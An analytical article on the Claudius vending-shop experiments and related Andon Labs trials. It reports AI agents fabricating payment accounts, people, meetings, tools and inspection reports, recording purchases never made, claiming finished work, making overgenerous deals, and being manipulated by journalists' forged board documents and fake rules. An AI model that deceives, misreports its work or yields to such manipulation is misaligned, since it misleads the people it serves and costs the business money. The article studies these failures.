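Claudius told the employee who had questioned the discount that they had made an excellent point, and that such a concentrated customer base brought both opportunities and challenges. After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius may have forgotten its plan to end discounts, especially if it never saved the decision in its notes. It may also have dropped the plan because other employees argued for discounts, just as it had adopted the plan because one employee argued against them.

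Some evidence suggests that forgetting was not the whole problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines at several companies, lists discounts among its agents' common mistakes and says the agents gave discounts even when explicitly told not to. An agent's standing instructions normally stay in its context window, so it does not have to remember them.

### The helpfulness explanation

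Anthropic and Andon both trace the discounts to how developers train chat models. Developers reward the models for answers that satisfy the person asking, which suits most requests, such as rewriting an email. In a shop, however, the business loses whatever the customer saves. Petersson told Latent Space that when people asked for something for free, the helpful assistant's answer was obviously yes.

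In its first report, Anthropic speculated that training for helpfulness contributed to these problems. In December it wrote that it suspected this training was behind many of them, with the models acting like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon was more confident, writing that it was often obvious its agents had been trained to be helpful chatbots.

The explanation also fits Andon's finding that reminders of the profit goal helped. The agents could evidently take profit into account, but they had to weigh one instruction to earn money against constant requests for favours.

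Several observations count against a simple version of the theory, in which the model's default answer is yes:

- Claudius could say no. It refused requests for methamphetamine and medieval weapons. This is still compatible with assistant training, since developers also train assistants to refuse harmful requests, but it means the theory can only cover requests that look harmless.
- The same model was strict when it had few customers. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of its own trial, republished by To Vima, Claudius on Sonnet 3.7 stuck to the rules while only a handful of staff could message it. It weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined and kept negotiating. Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius may have come apart because its context window had filled up, which would make the volume of conversation important as well as the training.
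- Some later Claude models, which Anthropic also trains to be helpful, have withheld refunds from simulated customers. So this training doesn't always make a model generous.

Some of the mistakes also look more like poor judgement than kindness. During the "Happy Hour" at one of Andon's machines, the agent offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless, but the customer told it to do the maths correctly and it agreed to $50,000 of credit. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so the shop received no money. Andon put the direct loss at $49,000. A wish to please may explain why the agent wanted to make this deal, but not why it then described the $1,000 to Andon as a major injection of cash.

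Anthropic could test whether training the model to be helpful caused the unwise discounts by giving the phase-one model reliable records, a list of valid codes and a separate context window for each customer, without changing its training. If the unwise discounts stopped, helpfulness was at most a small part of the problem. If they continued even when the model had all the relevant figures, the helpfulness theory would look much stronger. Phase two does not provide this comparison because Anthropic changed the model and the tools together.

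### Seymour Cash

Anthropic and Andon's most direct response to the discounts was to give Claudius an AI manager. Claudius was not prioritizing the shop's finances, Petersson said, so Andon added a second agent to monitor Claudius and instructed it to be as capitalistic and profit-minded as possible. The new agent was named Seymour Cash after a chaotic staff vote.

Claudius went on dealing with customers, while Seymour Cash was responsible for the long-term health of the business. It had three means of control:

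- It set targets with a tool for "objectives and key results", a common management method that pairs a goal with a number to measure it by.
- It approved or refused financial decisions, including special treatment for customers. Graham described the two agents to CBS News as negotiating until they settled on a price to offer the employee.
- It received Claudius's reports in a Slack channel set up for the two agents, where they also discussed strategy.

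Requiring a manager's approval for large discounts is reasonable, and many human shops do it, partly because the manager doesn't have to face the disappointed customer. But Seymour Cash relied heavily on Claudius's account of each case, and Claudius tended to take the customer's side.

In a memo that Anthropic published, Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, which it said was 208% of target. It also told Claudius that the shop had earned $2,649.20 towards its third-quarter revenue target of $15,000 and had $12,287.25 left to earn. Subtracting the earnings from the target gives $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more than Seymour Cash stated. It may have mixed figures from two different times or subtracted badly. The error is only about half a percent and probably did no harm, but checking the numbers was a large part of Seymour Cash's job.

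The choice of target matters more. In late August 2025, Andon put the total sales of all seven of its machines since their installation at a little over $14,000, so a target of $15,000 in one quarter was very ambitious. The target was also for revenue, which a shop can raise by selling at a loss. The memo's minimum margin of 50% would have prevented this if the agents had kept to it. But the memo also told Claudius to watch the tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery", a business term for winning back unhappy customers, often by compensating them.

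### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour Cash, the AI manager, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. Seymour Cash also turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but according to Anthropic, it approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Over the same period, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled.

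The approval rate alone doesn't prove that Seymour Cash was too lenient, because Claudius may have stopped proposing the worst deals once it had to justify them, leaving more deserving requests. Anthropic did not publish a sample of the requests. The rise in refunds and credits is a more serious problem, because it suggests that Claudius and Seymour Cash were still giving money away in other ways.

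A refund can easily cost the shop more than the discount it replaces. Suppose the shop buys an item for $12 and sells it for $20. The table compares what can happen next.

| What the shop does | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Sells the item at full price | $8 profit |
| Sells it with 25% off | $3 profit |
| Refunds the $20 and gets back an item it can resell | $0 |
| Keeps the $20 but gives $20 of credit, which the customer spends on another item that cost $12 | $4 loss |
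| Refunds the $20 and lets the customer keep the item | $12 loss |

The discount costs the shop $5 and still leaves it a profit. A full refund costs it $20, and a returned item with a customer's name or design on it is of little use. Store credit usually costs less than a cash refund because the shop spends only what it paid for the goods, and some customers never use the credit.

A shop owes the customer a refund when an order never arrives, and it loses little if it had not yet bought the goods. Anthropic does not say how many of the refunds were of this kind. Phase two also brought new machines, which probably meant more orders and more problems, but Anthropic does not say whether it adjusted the figures for the number of sales.

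Anthropic also did not publish the dollar amounts of the discounts and refunds, so the overall effect on profit is unknown. For example, if discounts averaging $3 fell from 100 to 20, the shop would save $240. If refunds averaging $15 rose from 10 to 30 over the same period, they would cost an extra $300 and cancel that saving. If they rose only from 5 to 15, they would cost an extra $150 and the shop would still come out ahead. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its CEO.

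### Why the manager kept agreeing

Backlund told Latent Space how the approvals came about. Seymour Cash would start as a tough CEO who watched the margins. Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour Cash would make an exception. Their views grew closer the longer they talked.

The two agents shared many weaknesses, which Anthropic attributes to their running on the same underlying model. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each let through half of all bad deals, only a quarter get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but half still do when their mistakes are identical. Different instructions can make two copies of a model behave somewhat differently, but these two did not differ enough.

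Petersson guesses that the models still tend to act as helpful assistants, however hard Andon pushes them to be something else. When two of them talk for hours, he suggests, their own messages fill the context window and crowd out information from the rest of the shop, and they drift back towards the behaviour they were trained for. Neither company has tested this.

An exchange in Andon's safety report illustrates the problem. Andon does not name the office, but the set-up matches Anthropic's, with a CEO agent above two operations agents. After a customer suggested selling gym memberships, an operations agent wrote that this could bring in more than $500 a month "with zero risk" and promised a proposal within two hours. The CEO agent, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, repeated both claims as facts and called the plan an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". A useful manager would have asked where the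 $500 figure came from and who had agreed to buy a membership.

The staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash, with fewer customers to interrupt them at night, had been writing to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", though Anthropic's machines were on only two continents. Claudius replied by listing the same achievements and added that 27 notes documented the journey.

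Other Claude models have done this too. Anthropic compares the episode to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it described when it released Claude 4, a tendency for long conversations to drift towards spiritual themes. When Andon used software to group the agents' messages by meaning, a language model labelled one cluster as religious, existential and concerned with transcendence.

Most of this was harmless, though Andon had to pay for the text. But Andon reports that in extreme cases the agents' language created such urgency that they stopped using their tools efficiently. In one case, customers wanted refunds, which Andon's staff had to process by hand, and the staff did not respond for a while. After about half an hour, the CEO agent was writing in capitals about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and the destruction of its empire, and creating many useless notes and tasks.

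More forceful instructions eventually stopped the all-night conversations, but Anthropic still concluded that the CEO had not helped much and might even have been a hindrance. Anthropic was somewhat more positive in its video, where it said the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and the underlying architecture changed. It also said that having Claude as both CEO and store manager was probably "just too similar".

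### Firmer instructions or tired customers

If Seymour Cash approved almost everything, something else may have caused much of the 80% fall in discounts. Anthropic also attributes the fall to better prompts, which made Claudius less inclined to give unwise discounts, and to customers beginning to tire of pressing it for deals.

The number of discounts could have fallen because customers got tired of asking, even if Claudius was no harder to persuade. If 100 people ask for a discount and 50 get one, and later only 20 ask and 10 get one, the number of discounts falls by 80% although Claudius grants half the requests both times. The share of requests granted would show whether Claudius had become harder to persuade, but Anthropic reports only the change in the number of discounts.

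Customers clearly still asked for deals, since Claudius sent its AI manager more than 900 requests for leniency. Anthropic says that staff had largely moved on to other tricks. Some may have found that complaining about an order now got them more than asking for a discount, which would help explain why refunds rose while discounts fell.

The Wall Street Journal trial is a partial test of whether the new set-up could resist haggling, because its reporters had only just met Claudius and were not tired of asking. They had spent a week getting free goods out of the phase-one version when Anthropic brought in the phase-two version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash as CEO. Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius refused to cut prices or take special requests. The new set-up could therefore resist ordinary haggling for a time, but everything became free again when a reporter produced forged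 company documents.

The new model, the instructions and the CEO were introduced together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The CEO seems the least likely of the three to be the main reason for the improvement. Its memo about the third quarter shows that it was running by September 2025 at the latest, but The Decoder reads Anthropic's profit chart as showing steady weekly profits only from October. Firmer instructions probably did more, although Andon's agents had earlier ignored explicit instructions not to give discounts, so the instructions may have worked only because the model was newer. Having to ask the CEO for approval may also have discouraged some discounts, even though it approved nearly every request.

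### Claudius and Seymour Cash in 2026

By 2026, Seymour Cash handled new projects and Claudius handled daily requests, so the two agents no longer had to argue over every favour for a customer.

Andon still uses an AI boss in its larger businesses. According to Lichtenberg, a lead agent acts as CEO in its shops and cafés, while other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. But Backlund told Latent Space that Andon had not explored such arrangements enough, and that its sense of what doesn't work was based mostly on earlier models.

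Dividing the work created a new problem because both agents could now buy things. Backlund described a recent case in which they were discussing who should buy an item. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy it, said that it had full control of the situation and ordered Claudius to step away. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time. It completed the purchase and cheerfully reported this directly below Seymour Cash's message. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job later. Petersson said he and Backlund half expected Claudius to be fired.

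In August 2025, Andon had written that after months of work it had not seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep a CEO's decision. Claudius seems to have missed the order rather than defied it, so the purchase doesn't really contradict that. Another strict instruction from Seymour Cash would not have helped, because Claudius was not reading its messages while it paid. The shop could prevent similar mistakes by letting only one agent at a time open a checkout for a given item, or by making Claudius check for new messages just before confirming a purchase.

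## Invented payment details and false records

In phase one, customers could pay Claudius through Venmo, but Anthropic reports that "for a time" Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. Misdirected payments can lose a shop money even if it prices its goods sensibly and refuses every discount. Researchers call it hallucination when a model presents something false as fact.

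Anthropic does not say how long this went on, how many customers got the wrong details, or whether anyone lost money. If no account of that name existed, a customer would have found nothing on Venmo and asked again, and the shop would have lost some time and perhaps a few sales.

The invented account could have cost the shop more than it did. Suppose an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20. A customer who takes it from the fridge and can't find the account may forget to pay, and the shop loses $12. If the invented name belongs to a stranger, the customer may send the stranger $20 and can fairly say they followed the shop's instructions. The shop then loses $12 if it lets the customer keep the item, or $20 if it takes the item back and repays them. Fraudsters also ask people to pay into unfamiliar accounts, so a customer who notices the mistake has good reason to distrust the shop's next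 message about money.

### How a model makes up an account name

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, choosing text that is likely to follow what is already in its context window. When a customer asks how to pay, a likely reply includes an account name. If the real name is in the context window, the model will usually copy it. If the name isn't there, nothing marks it as missing, and the model can write a plausible name, such as one based on the name of the shop, as fluently as it would write the real one.

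Andon Labs has a similar explanation for why its agents sometimes give customers false information, for instance about the status of special orders. It says this can happen when the correct information no longer fits in the context window, or when the agent fails to check its claim with a tool.

The Venmo account was an easy detail to lose. Andon had added it only after special orders began. The excerpt of the instructions that Anthropic published has fields for Claudius's name, the shop's addresses and two email addresses, but none for a payment account, though the account may have appeared elsewhere in the instructions. If Claudius instead learned the account name from a message, it would eventually have lost access to the name unless it saved it. Claudius could also have asked Andon, but only if it noticed that it didn't know the name.

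Once Claudius had given out the invented name, it could copy the name from its own message the next time someone asked. The name could also get into its notes. A note looks the same whether Claudius took the contents from a reliable source or made them up, so it might later treat its own invention as a record. Human bookkeepers also copy errors forward, but they may remember something that contradicts the false entry, while Claudius had only the text in front of it. If a customer corrected it in one Slack conversation, the correction would last only if Claudius also changed the note.

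### Sarah, the blazer and the meeting with security

On 31 March and 1 April 2025, Claudius made up people and events as well as details. Anthropic gives this sequence:

1. On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody called Sarah worked there.
2. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find another company to restock the shop.
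3. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign its first contract with Andon. This is the address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons.
4. The next morning, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't do this, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its email tool could not send real emails, so they probably never arrived.
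5. Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting in which security had told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. No such meeting took place.
6. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been writing Claudius very short messages, while Claudius wrote formal business letters. While it thought it was human, Claudius objected that his manner was unprofessional and announced that it was ending its agreement with Andon. It also wrongly believed it was using email rather than Slack, which may have made the quarrel worse because a one-line reply looks ruder in an email.

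As with the Venmo account, Claudius filled gaps with plausible details and then built on them. It used an invented visit to sign a contract to support its side of the argument with Andon, and an invented meeting with security to explain everything that had gone before. Its note about that meeting helped to end the episode, but Claudius was left with a false account of what had happened.

However, missing information can't be the whole explanation. Claudius's standing instructions described it as "a digital agent", so it probably had the correct information and contradicted it anyway. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what set off the confusion or how Claudius recovered. Anthropic's report on phase two describes no similar episode.

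### Tools that replace memory

Several of the tools that Anthropic added in phase two supply facts that Claudius previously had to remember. The clearest example is the tool that creates payment links. It determines where the money goes, so Claudius doesn't need to know the account name. The links also protect the shop against unpaid orders.

| Tool or procedure | What Claudius no longer has to remember | What it can still get wrong |
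|---|---|---|
| Payment links | Which account receives the money | It can type an account name, or an invented link, instead of using the tool |
| Customer and order records | Who ordered what, and from which supplier | It can record a purchase that it never made |
| Costs in the inventory system | What the shop paid for its stock | It can state a cost without looking it up |
| Reminders | When to check on an order | It can check its own false note instead of asking the seller |
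| Required research on new products | The price and delivery time | It can make false statements about anything else |

Claudius's tools get their information from different sources. A payment system stores its own account details, and a seller's website shows the current price regardless of what Claudius believes. An order record may contain only what Claudius wrote there. In that case, the database helps Claudius remember, but it also preserves any false entries.

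Claudius also has to consult its records. Luna, the agent that manages Andon's San Francisco store, more recently failed to do so. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first had to be reminded of a policy it had written itself.

### Cash that wasn't there and orders nobody placed

During the Wall Street Journal's trial, the reporter Joanna Stern came in one morning to find a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash. Claudius had said it had left the money there for her. Stern's account in To Vima places this in the first part of the trial, when the phase-one version was running the shop. The incident is a smaller repeat of that version's promise to deliver goods in person, and it doesn't show whether the phase-two version would have done the same. The machine had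 no sensors to detect what was in or around it. Stern stocked the shelves and logged the contents herself, so Claudius depended on other people's reports for facts about its own shop.

In 2026, Andon's agent Vendo made a more serious mistake while buying supplies for Fortune's conference in Arizona. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) says Claude powers Andon's technology but does not give the version, so the trial can't be compared directly with either phase of the shop.

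A false note of this kind is worse than no note. Without the note, Vendo could have gone through the requests later, found one without a purchase and placed the order. Because the note recorded the item as already bought, Vendo had reason to skip the request. A reminder to check the order would have led it back to the same note.

Lichtenberg doesn't explain how the false notes came about. Vendo may have written them when it decided to buy something or asked a person to approve a purchase, then turned to another request before finishing. Petersson blamed the number of simultaneous requests.

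An agent that handles more orders is likely to make more false records, even if it is just as careful with each one. Suppose it records 95% of orders correctly and its mistakes are independent. Across 40 orders, it will get two records wrong on average, and the chance that every record is right is about 13% (0.95^40).

Andon could prevent this error by no longer letting the agent mark items as bought. The ordering system would mark an item only after receiving an order number from the seller, and anything without a number would stay on the list. More resistance to manipulation would not have helped, since Vendo turned down a forged letter during the same trial and still could not keep an accurate list of its own purchases.

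AI agents doing other kinds of work also report tasks as finished when they may not be. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) about someone who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files to check and fix. Claude Code replied that all 80 were done and supplied a full report. Fortune cites the case as an example of agents that appear to lie about their work.

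### Inventions at Andon's other machines

The August 2025 safety report from Andon Labs gives three longer examples, none involving Claude. Andon's founders asked the questions in each.

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a program that put items into an Amazon shopping cart and stopped just before payment. Backlund doubted this and asked for the program's name and inputs. The agent called it "amz_cart_stager", listed five inputs, including delivery speed, and said its checkout links expired after 15 minutes. Backlund then threatened to replace the model or shut the system down. The agent promised to stop preparing carts, without admitting that it had never been able to prepare them, and asked for someone to buy an Apple Watch for $299.

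The other two examples come from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model whose reasoning Andon could read. Petersson asked who on its team made sure prices were fair, and the model described a pricing department with four members. When he asked for their names, it reasoned that it had none and should not make up real ones, then chose four plausible names and presented them as staff.

Petersson also asked this model for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the model noted that it had no such file and could not send email, and it considered asking him where the file was. Instead it gave him a made-up Google Drive link and said it had emailed him a copy. It also gave him a summary in which inspectors had found no fire hazards and only minor wear on the cabinet hinges.

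Andon says that nearly all the deception it found consisted of "fabricating something that does not exist to please a customer". The company's online summary, *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs Safety Report* (2025), calls such cases deliberate deception. In the full report, Andon is more careful and says that deception can be hard to distinguish from hallucination and forgetfulness. The inspection report case is the strongest evidence for deception, because the model had written that it lacked the file before claiming to have it. No comparable record exists for Claudius and the Venmo account. The shop had a real account, so a lapse of memory is enough to explain that mistake.

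Petersson's questions also made invention more likely because they assumed that the pricing team and the document existed. Customers often ask questions with built-in assumptions without meaning to test anything, such as "Has my order shipped?", which assumes that someone placed the order. Andon published selected examples rather than rates, so the examples do not show which models invent things most often.

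Errors like these are hard to catch. Andon uses other language models to monitor its agents' messages, but to save money it shows them only short, overlapping stretches of text. It concedes that these models often cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth. A message in capital letters about a payment apocalypse stands out, whereas "I've ordered it" looks normal whether or not it is true. Andon also occasionally has a reasoning model search much longer stretches of the history for misbehaviour. This makes contradictions easier to find, but by then the customer has already received the false answer.

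More capable models still invent things. Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids while earning a record balance in Andon's simulated shop, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Better memory would probably not have prevented this, because the false bids were useful to the model.

Payment links work well because the shop has one correct account and a program can supply it every time. Anthropic could add a second program to block any message containing other payment details. But each such check covers only a statement that someone thought of in advance, and nobody would have written one for claims about cash beside a cabinet or a contract signed at the Simpsons' house. A database couldn't have supplied Petersson's inspection report either, because there wasn't one, and the model needed to say so.

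## False claims, forged documents and unlawful deals

Claudius made up facts and believed facts that its customers made up. The tools it gained in phase two did little to help it check customers' claims, since a web search can't show whether a whole department has voted for something. Anthropic's staff, and later reporters at the Wall Street Journal, fooled the improved shop mostly by lying to it about what other people had decided.

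### The election of a human CEO

Andon asked Claudius to hold a vote on a name for the new CEO agent. Petersson told Latent Space that one man suggested "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that he was talking to Apple's Tim Cook and that Cook had agreed that every Apple employee had voted for the name. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for it and called this revolutionary for democracy.

According to Anthropic, an employee named Mihir made another suggestion, "Big Dawg", and a colleague said that their entire part of the company had voted for it. Claudius believed this without any evidence. The colleague then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had won election as the actual CEO of the business.

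In Petersson's slightly different account, a man told Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO, rather than what to call the CEO, and then got all his friends to vote for him. Petersson says the human CEO resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to wrest control back from him, though both may be true.

Claudius counted votes that nobody had cast, which it could have avoided by accepting one vote from each Slack account. It also let a customer change the question being voted on. An accurate count would not have fixed this second mistake, because Claudius had no power to appoint its own boss, however many people voted.

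The name mattered little, but the same trick could cost the shop money. If Claudius lets one customer speak for a whole department, that customer can easily supply the five other requests that Petersson wanted Claudius to wait for before stocking a new product.

### A security guard at $10 an hour

A member of Anthropic's Education team told Claudius that several people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

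Claudius offered a job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, it backed down and said the CEO would have to approve the job anyway. It apparently knew about the approval rule when it made the offer but didn't mention it.

Hiring a guard made little business sense even at the unlawfully low wage of $10 an hour. The sales figures in Seymour Cash's memo imply a daily target of about $197, of which the shop would keep about $98 at a 50% margin. An eight-hour shift would cost $80, so the guard would have to prevent more than $80 of losses a day to save the shop money.

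Claudius could first have checked whether anything was missing. By phase two it had inventory records, so it could have asked Andon to count the stock and compared the count with recorded sales. That would have tested the employee's claim and shown how much any thefts had cost.

### Gold bars and sign-offs

Staff also convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. This was harmless, but it meant that one customer could change how Claudius behaved towards everyone else, and might also be able to add a discount in the same way.

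The required price check should help against the staff who tried to buy gold bars below market value, but only if the customer has to accept quickly. Suppose Claudius checks the price on Monday, finds that a bar is worth $980, and offers it for $1,000 until Friday. If the bar's value rises to $1,050 by then, the customer can buy it and gain $50 at the shop's expense. If the value falls, the customer can buy elsewhere and lose nothing.

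### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash saw a problem, and Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant.

Seymour Cash had found wholesale prices between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound and fixed the price at the midpoint, $0.65, or $260 for 400 lb. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier in January. The shop would then pay the engineer the difference in cash if the price had risen above $0.65, or the engineer would pay the shop if it had fallen below.

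The shop's result is therefore:

profit = 400 × ($0.65 − January price per pound)

| January price per pound | Engineer pays the supplier | Cash settlement | Shop's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays the shop $60 | $60 profit |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $0 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays the engineer $60 | $60 loss |
| $1.00 | $400 | Shop pays the engineer $140 | $140 loss |
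| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays the engineer $260 | $260 loss |

The engineer ends up paying $260 in every row, so the contract moves all the risk of a price change to the shop. The shop could gain at most $260, if onions became free, while its possible loss has no limit.

The shop would have charged nothing for taking this risk. Firms that trade such contracts often charge no separate fee, but they set the fixed price in their own favour. If Seymour Cash expected onions to cost $0.65 and had fixed the price at $0.70, the shop would have expected to make $20. The shop's memo ruled out any price with a margin below 50%, but the expected profit on the proposed deal was zero.

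Seymour Cash's terms also did not define January's "actual price", and the engineer would choose the supplier. If the engineer bought expensive onions at $1.20 a pound, the shop might owe $220 even if ordinary onions still cost $0.65. The $0.65 was also only the midpoint of the current prices Seymour Cash had found, which was a poor guide to January prices. Seymour Cash nevertheless suggested using the same model for other bulk orders.

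### Whether the law forbade it

Another employee stopped the deal by telling the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958. The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* bans contracts for the future delivery of onions only if they are made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". This is narrower than Anthropic's description of the Act as a law that very specifically bans contracts of this nature. Breaking the ban is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000.

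The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* defines a board of trade as an organised exchange or other trading facility, meaning a system in which many participants can accept each other's bids and offers. It excludes electronic systems that only let two parties negotiate a deal by exchanging messages, which fairly describes Slack. The 1958 Act therefore probably doesn't cover a private contract between the shop and one engineer.

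The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, has also distinguished exchange trading from private deals. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2011), it left the ban on onion futures in place but wrote that onion swaps "would seem to be permissible". Seymour Cash's contract closely fits the description of a swap, in which two parties exchange payments that depend on the price of something, without either having to sell it to the other.

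However, the contract may well have broken a different rule. Under the U.S. Code, only an "eligible contract participant" may enter into a swap outside a designated exchange, as the commission explained in *Agricultural Swaps* (Federal Register, 2011). A company can qualify if it has more than $10 million in assets, or a net worth of more than $1 million if the swap is connected with its business. An individual needs more than $10 million in investments, or more than $5 million if the swap manages a risk from something they own or owe.

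Anthropic would presumably qualify, but few engineers would, and Anthropic does not say which company would have been the legal party to the contract on the shop's side. So the deal was probably unlawful, but because of the parties involved rather than because it was for onions.

Seymour Cash caused this problem by settling in cash. The legal definition of a swap excludes a sale for later delivery if the parties intend to deliver the goods. The shop could have taken an ordinary order to supply 400 lb of onions in January for $1.30 a pound, with an expected margin of 50%. It would have lost money only if onions had cost more than twice as much as expected.

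After the employee mentioned the Act, Seymour Cash apologised for its "initial overreach" and cancelled the plan. Anthropic does not mention either agent looking up the law. Seymour Cash seems to have accepted the employee's word as readily as it had accepted the engineer's idea, and it was lucky that the advice was roughly right. Someone could also have made up a rule to stop the shop from charging for its goods, as a journalist later did.

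### Version one in the newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic asked the Wall Street Journal to be the first outsider to try the shop. Joanna Stern describes the three-week trial in the Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Andon installed a cabinet with a large fridge and a touch screen for payment, and Claudius started with $1,000. Journalists could ask for products and haggle over prices on Slack.

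The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one. While only a few people could message it, it said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and explained why an office machine should not sell cigarettes. The Journal then let nearly 70 journalists message it.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in the basement of Moscow State University. After hours and more than 140 messages between them, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour event at which everything would be free.

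Long's persistence matters because a customer needs to succeed only once. If each message independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 140 messages would work is about 76% (1 − 0.99^140). Messages in a real conversation build on each other, which probably helps the customer further.

The free event was meant to be temporary. But Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero, although the rule was fake and would have had no bearing on prices even if it were real.

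Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It also offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray. Stern writes that by then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

Each purchase in this version needed Stern's approval, so she presumably approved the PlayStation too. Andon's staff would probably have stopped such a purchase at Anthropic, but Stern had little reason to, because she was there to find out what Claudius would do.

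### Version two and the forged board

After a week, Anthropic brought in the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place individual orders of up to $80 without human approval. At first the two agents charged for everything and turned down special requests.

Long then returned with a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. According to the PDF, its purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She also produced board meeting notes that named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all sales for profit.

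Claudius told Seymour Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that someone was trying to usurp its authority by fraud. Seymour Cash replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that until then Claudius should not accept any orders based on the notes. But after the two agents talked further, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again.

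The newer version did better than the older one by recognising the forgery. Stern reports no such suspicion when Barry cited his fake rule. But recognising the forgery did not help, because the agents abandoned their correct conclusion after more discussion. Stern mentions no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

Seymour Cash's proposed check was also weak, because it would have accepted confirmation from any one of the four, who included a Rob and a Joanna, apparently Barry and Stern. Barry had already tricked the older version, and Stern was running the trial. If Seymour Cash took the names from the notes, it was letting the forger choose who could give that confirmation. It should have asked Andon, which had set up the business and would know whether it had a board.

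| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| AI manager | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | A person approved each one | Claudius could order up to $80 alone |
| Early behaviour | Refused a PlayStation and cigarettes | Ended free goods and refused price cuts |
| What undid it | Long persuasion and a fake company rule | Forged board documents |
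| Final prices | Zero | Zero |

Both versions served the same newsroom, but the comparison is not controlled, because the second version faced people who had practised on the first for a week. Long's documents took more work than Barry's message, which may mean that simpler tricks no longer succeeded. But Stern does not say whether anyone tried the old tricks again, or how many days the second version resisted.

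### Hundreds of dollars or $1,000

The Journal's headline gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars", but Stern writes in the article that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. The most likely explanation is that the Journal returned the PlayStation. For example, if the shop was down $1,100 and got $500 back, its loss would be $600.

This works only if "in the red" means Claudius had lost more than $1,000 overall. If it means the balance had fallen below −$1,000, the shop had also lost its starting $1,000, so its total loss was over $2,000. Returning one games console would not reduce that to hundreds of dollars. The headline fits the first meaning better, but the Journal published no accounts that would confirm this.

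Wilkins writes in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt when the experiment was practically over. Stern's figure is for the end of the first version's run, before the newer model took over. She gives no separate profit or loss for the second version, so we can't compare the two versions' financial results.

### A disaster or a road map

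Stern saw the trial as "a complete disaster", but Anthropic's Logan Graham saw each failure as something to fix. He called the journalists the most eloquent red teamers he had ever seen (red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses). He also said that earlier models would have done far worse, that even this chaos was enormous progress, and that a model like Claudius would probably make people a lot of money one day.

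Stern judged the project as a shop, and a shop that gives away its stock twice in three weeks has failed. Anthropic judged it as a test meant to find weaknesses. Its own staff had largely stopped looking for them, and the journalists found several within days.

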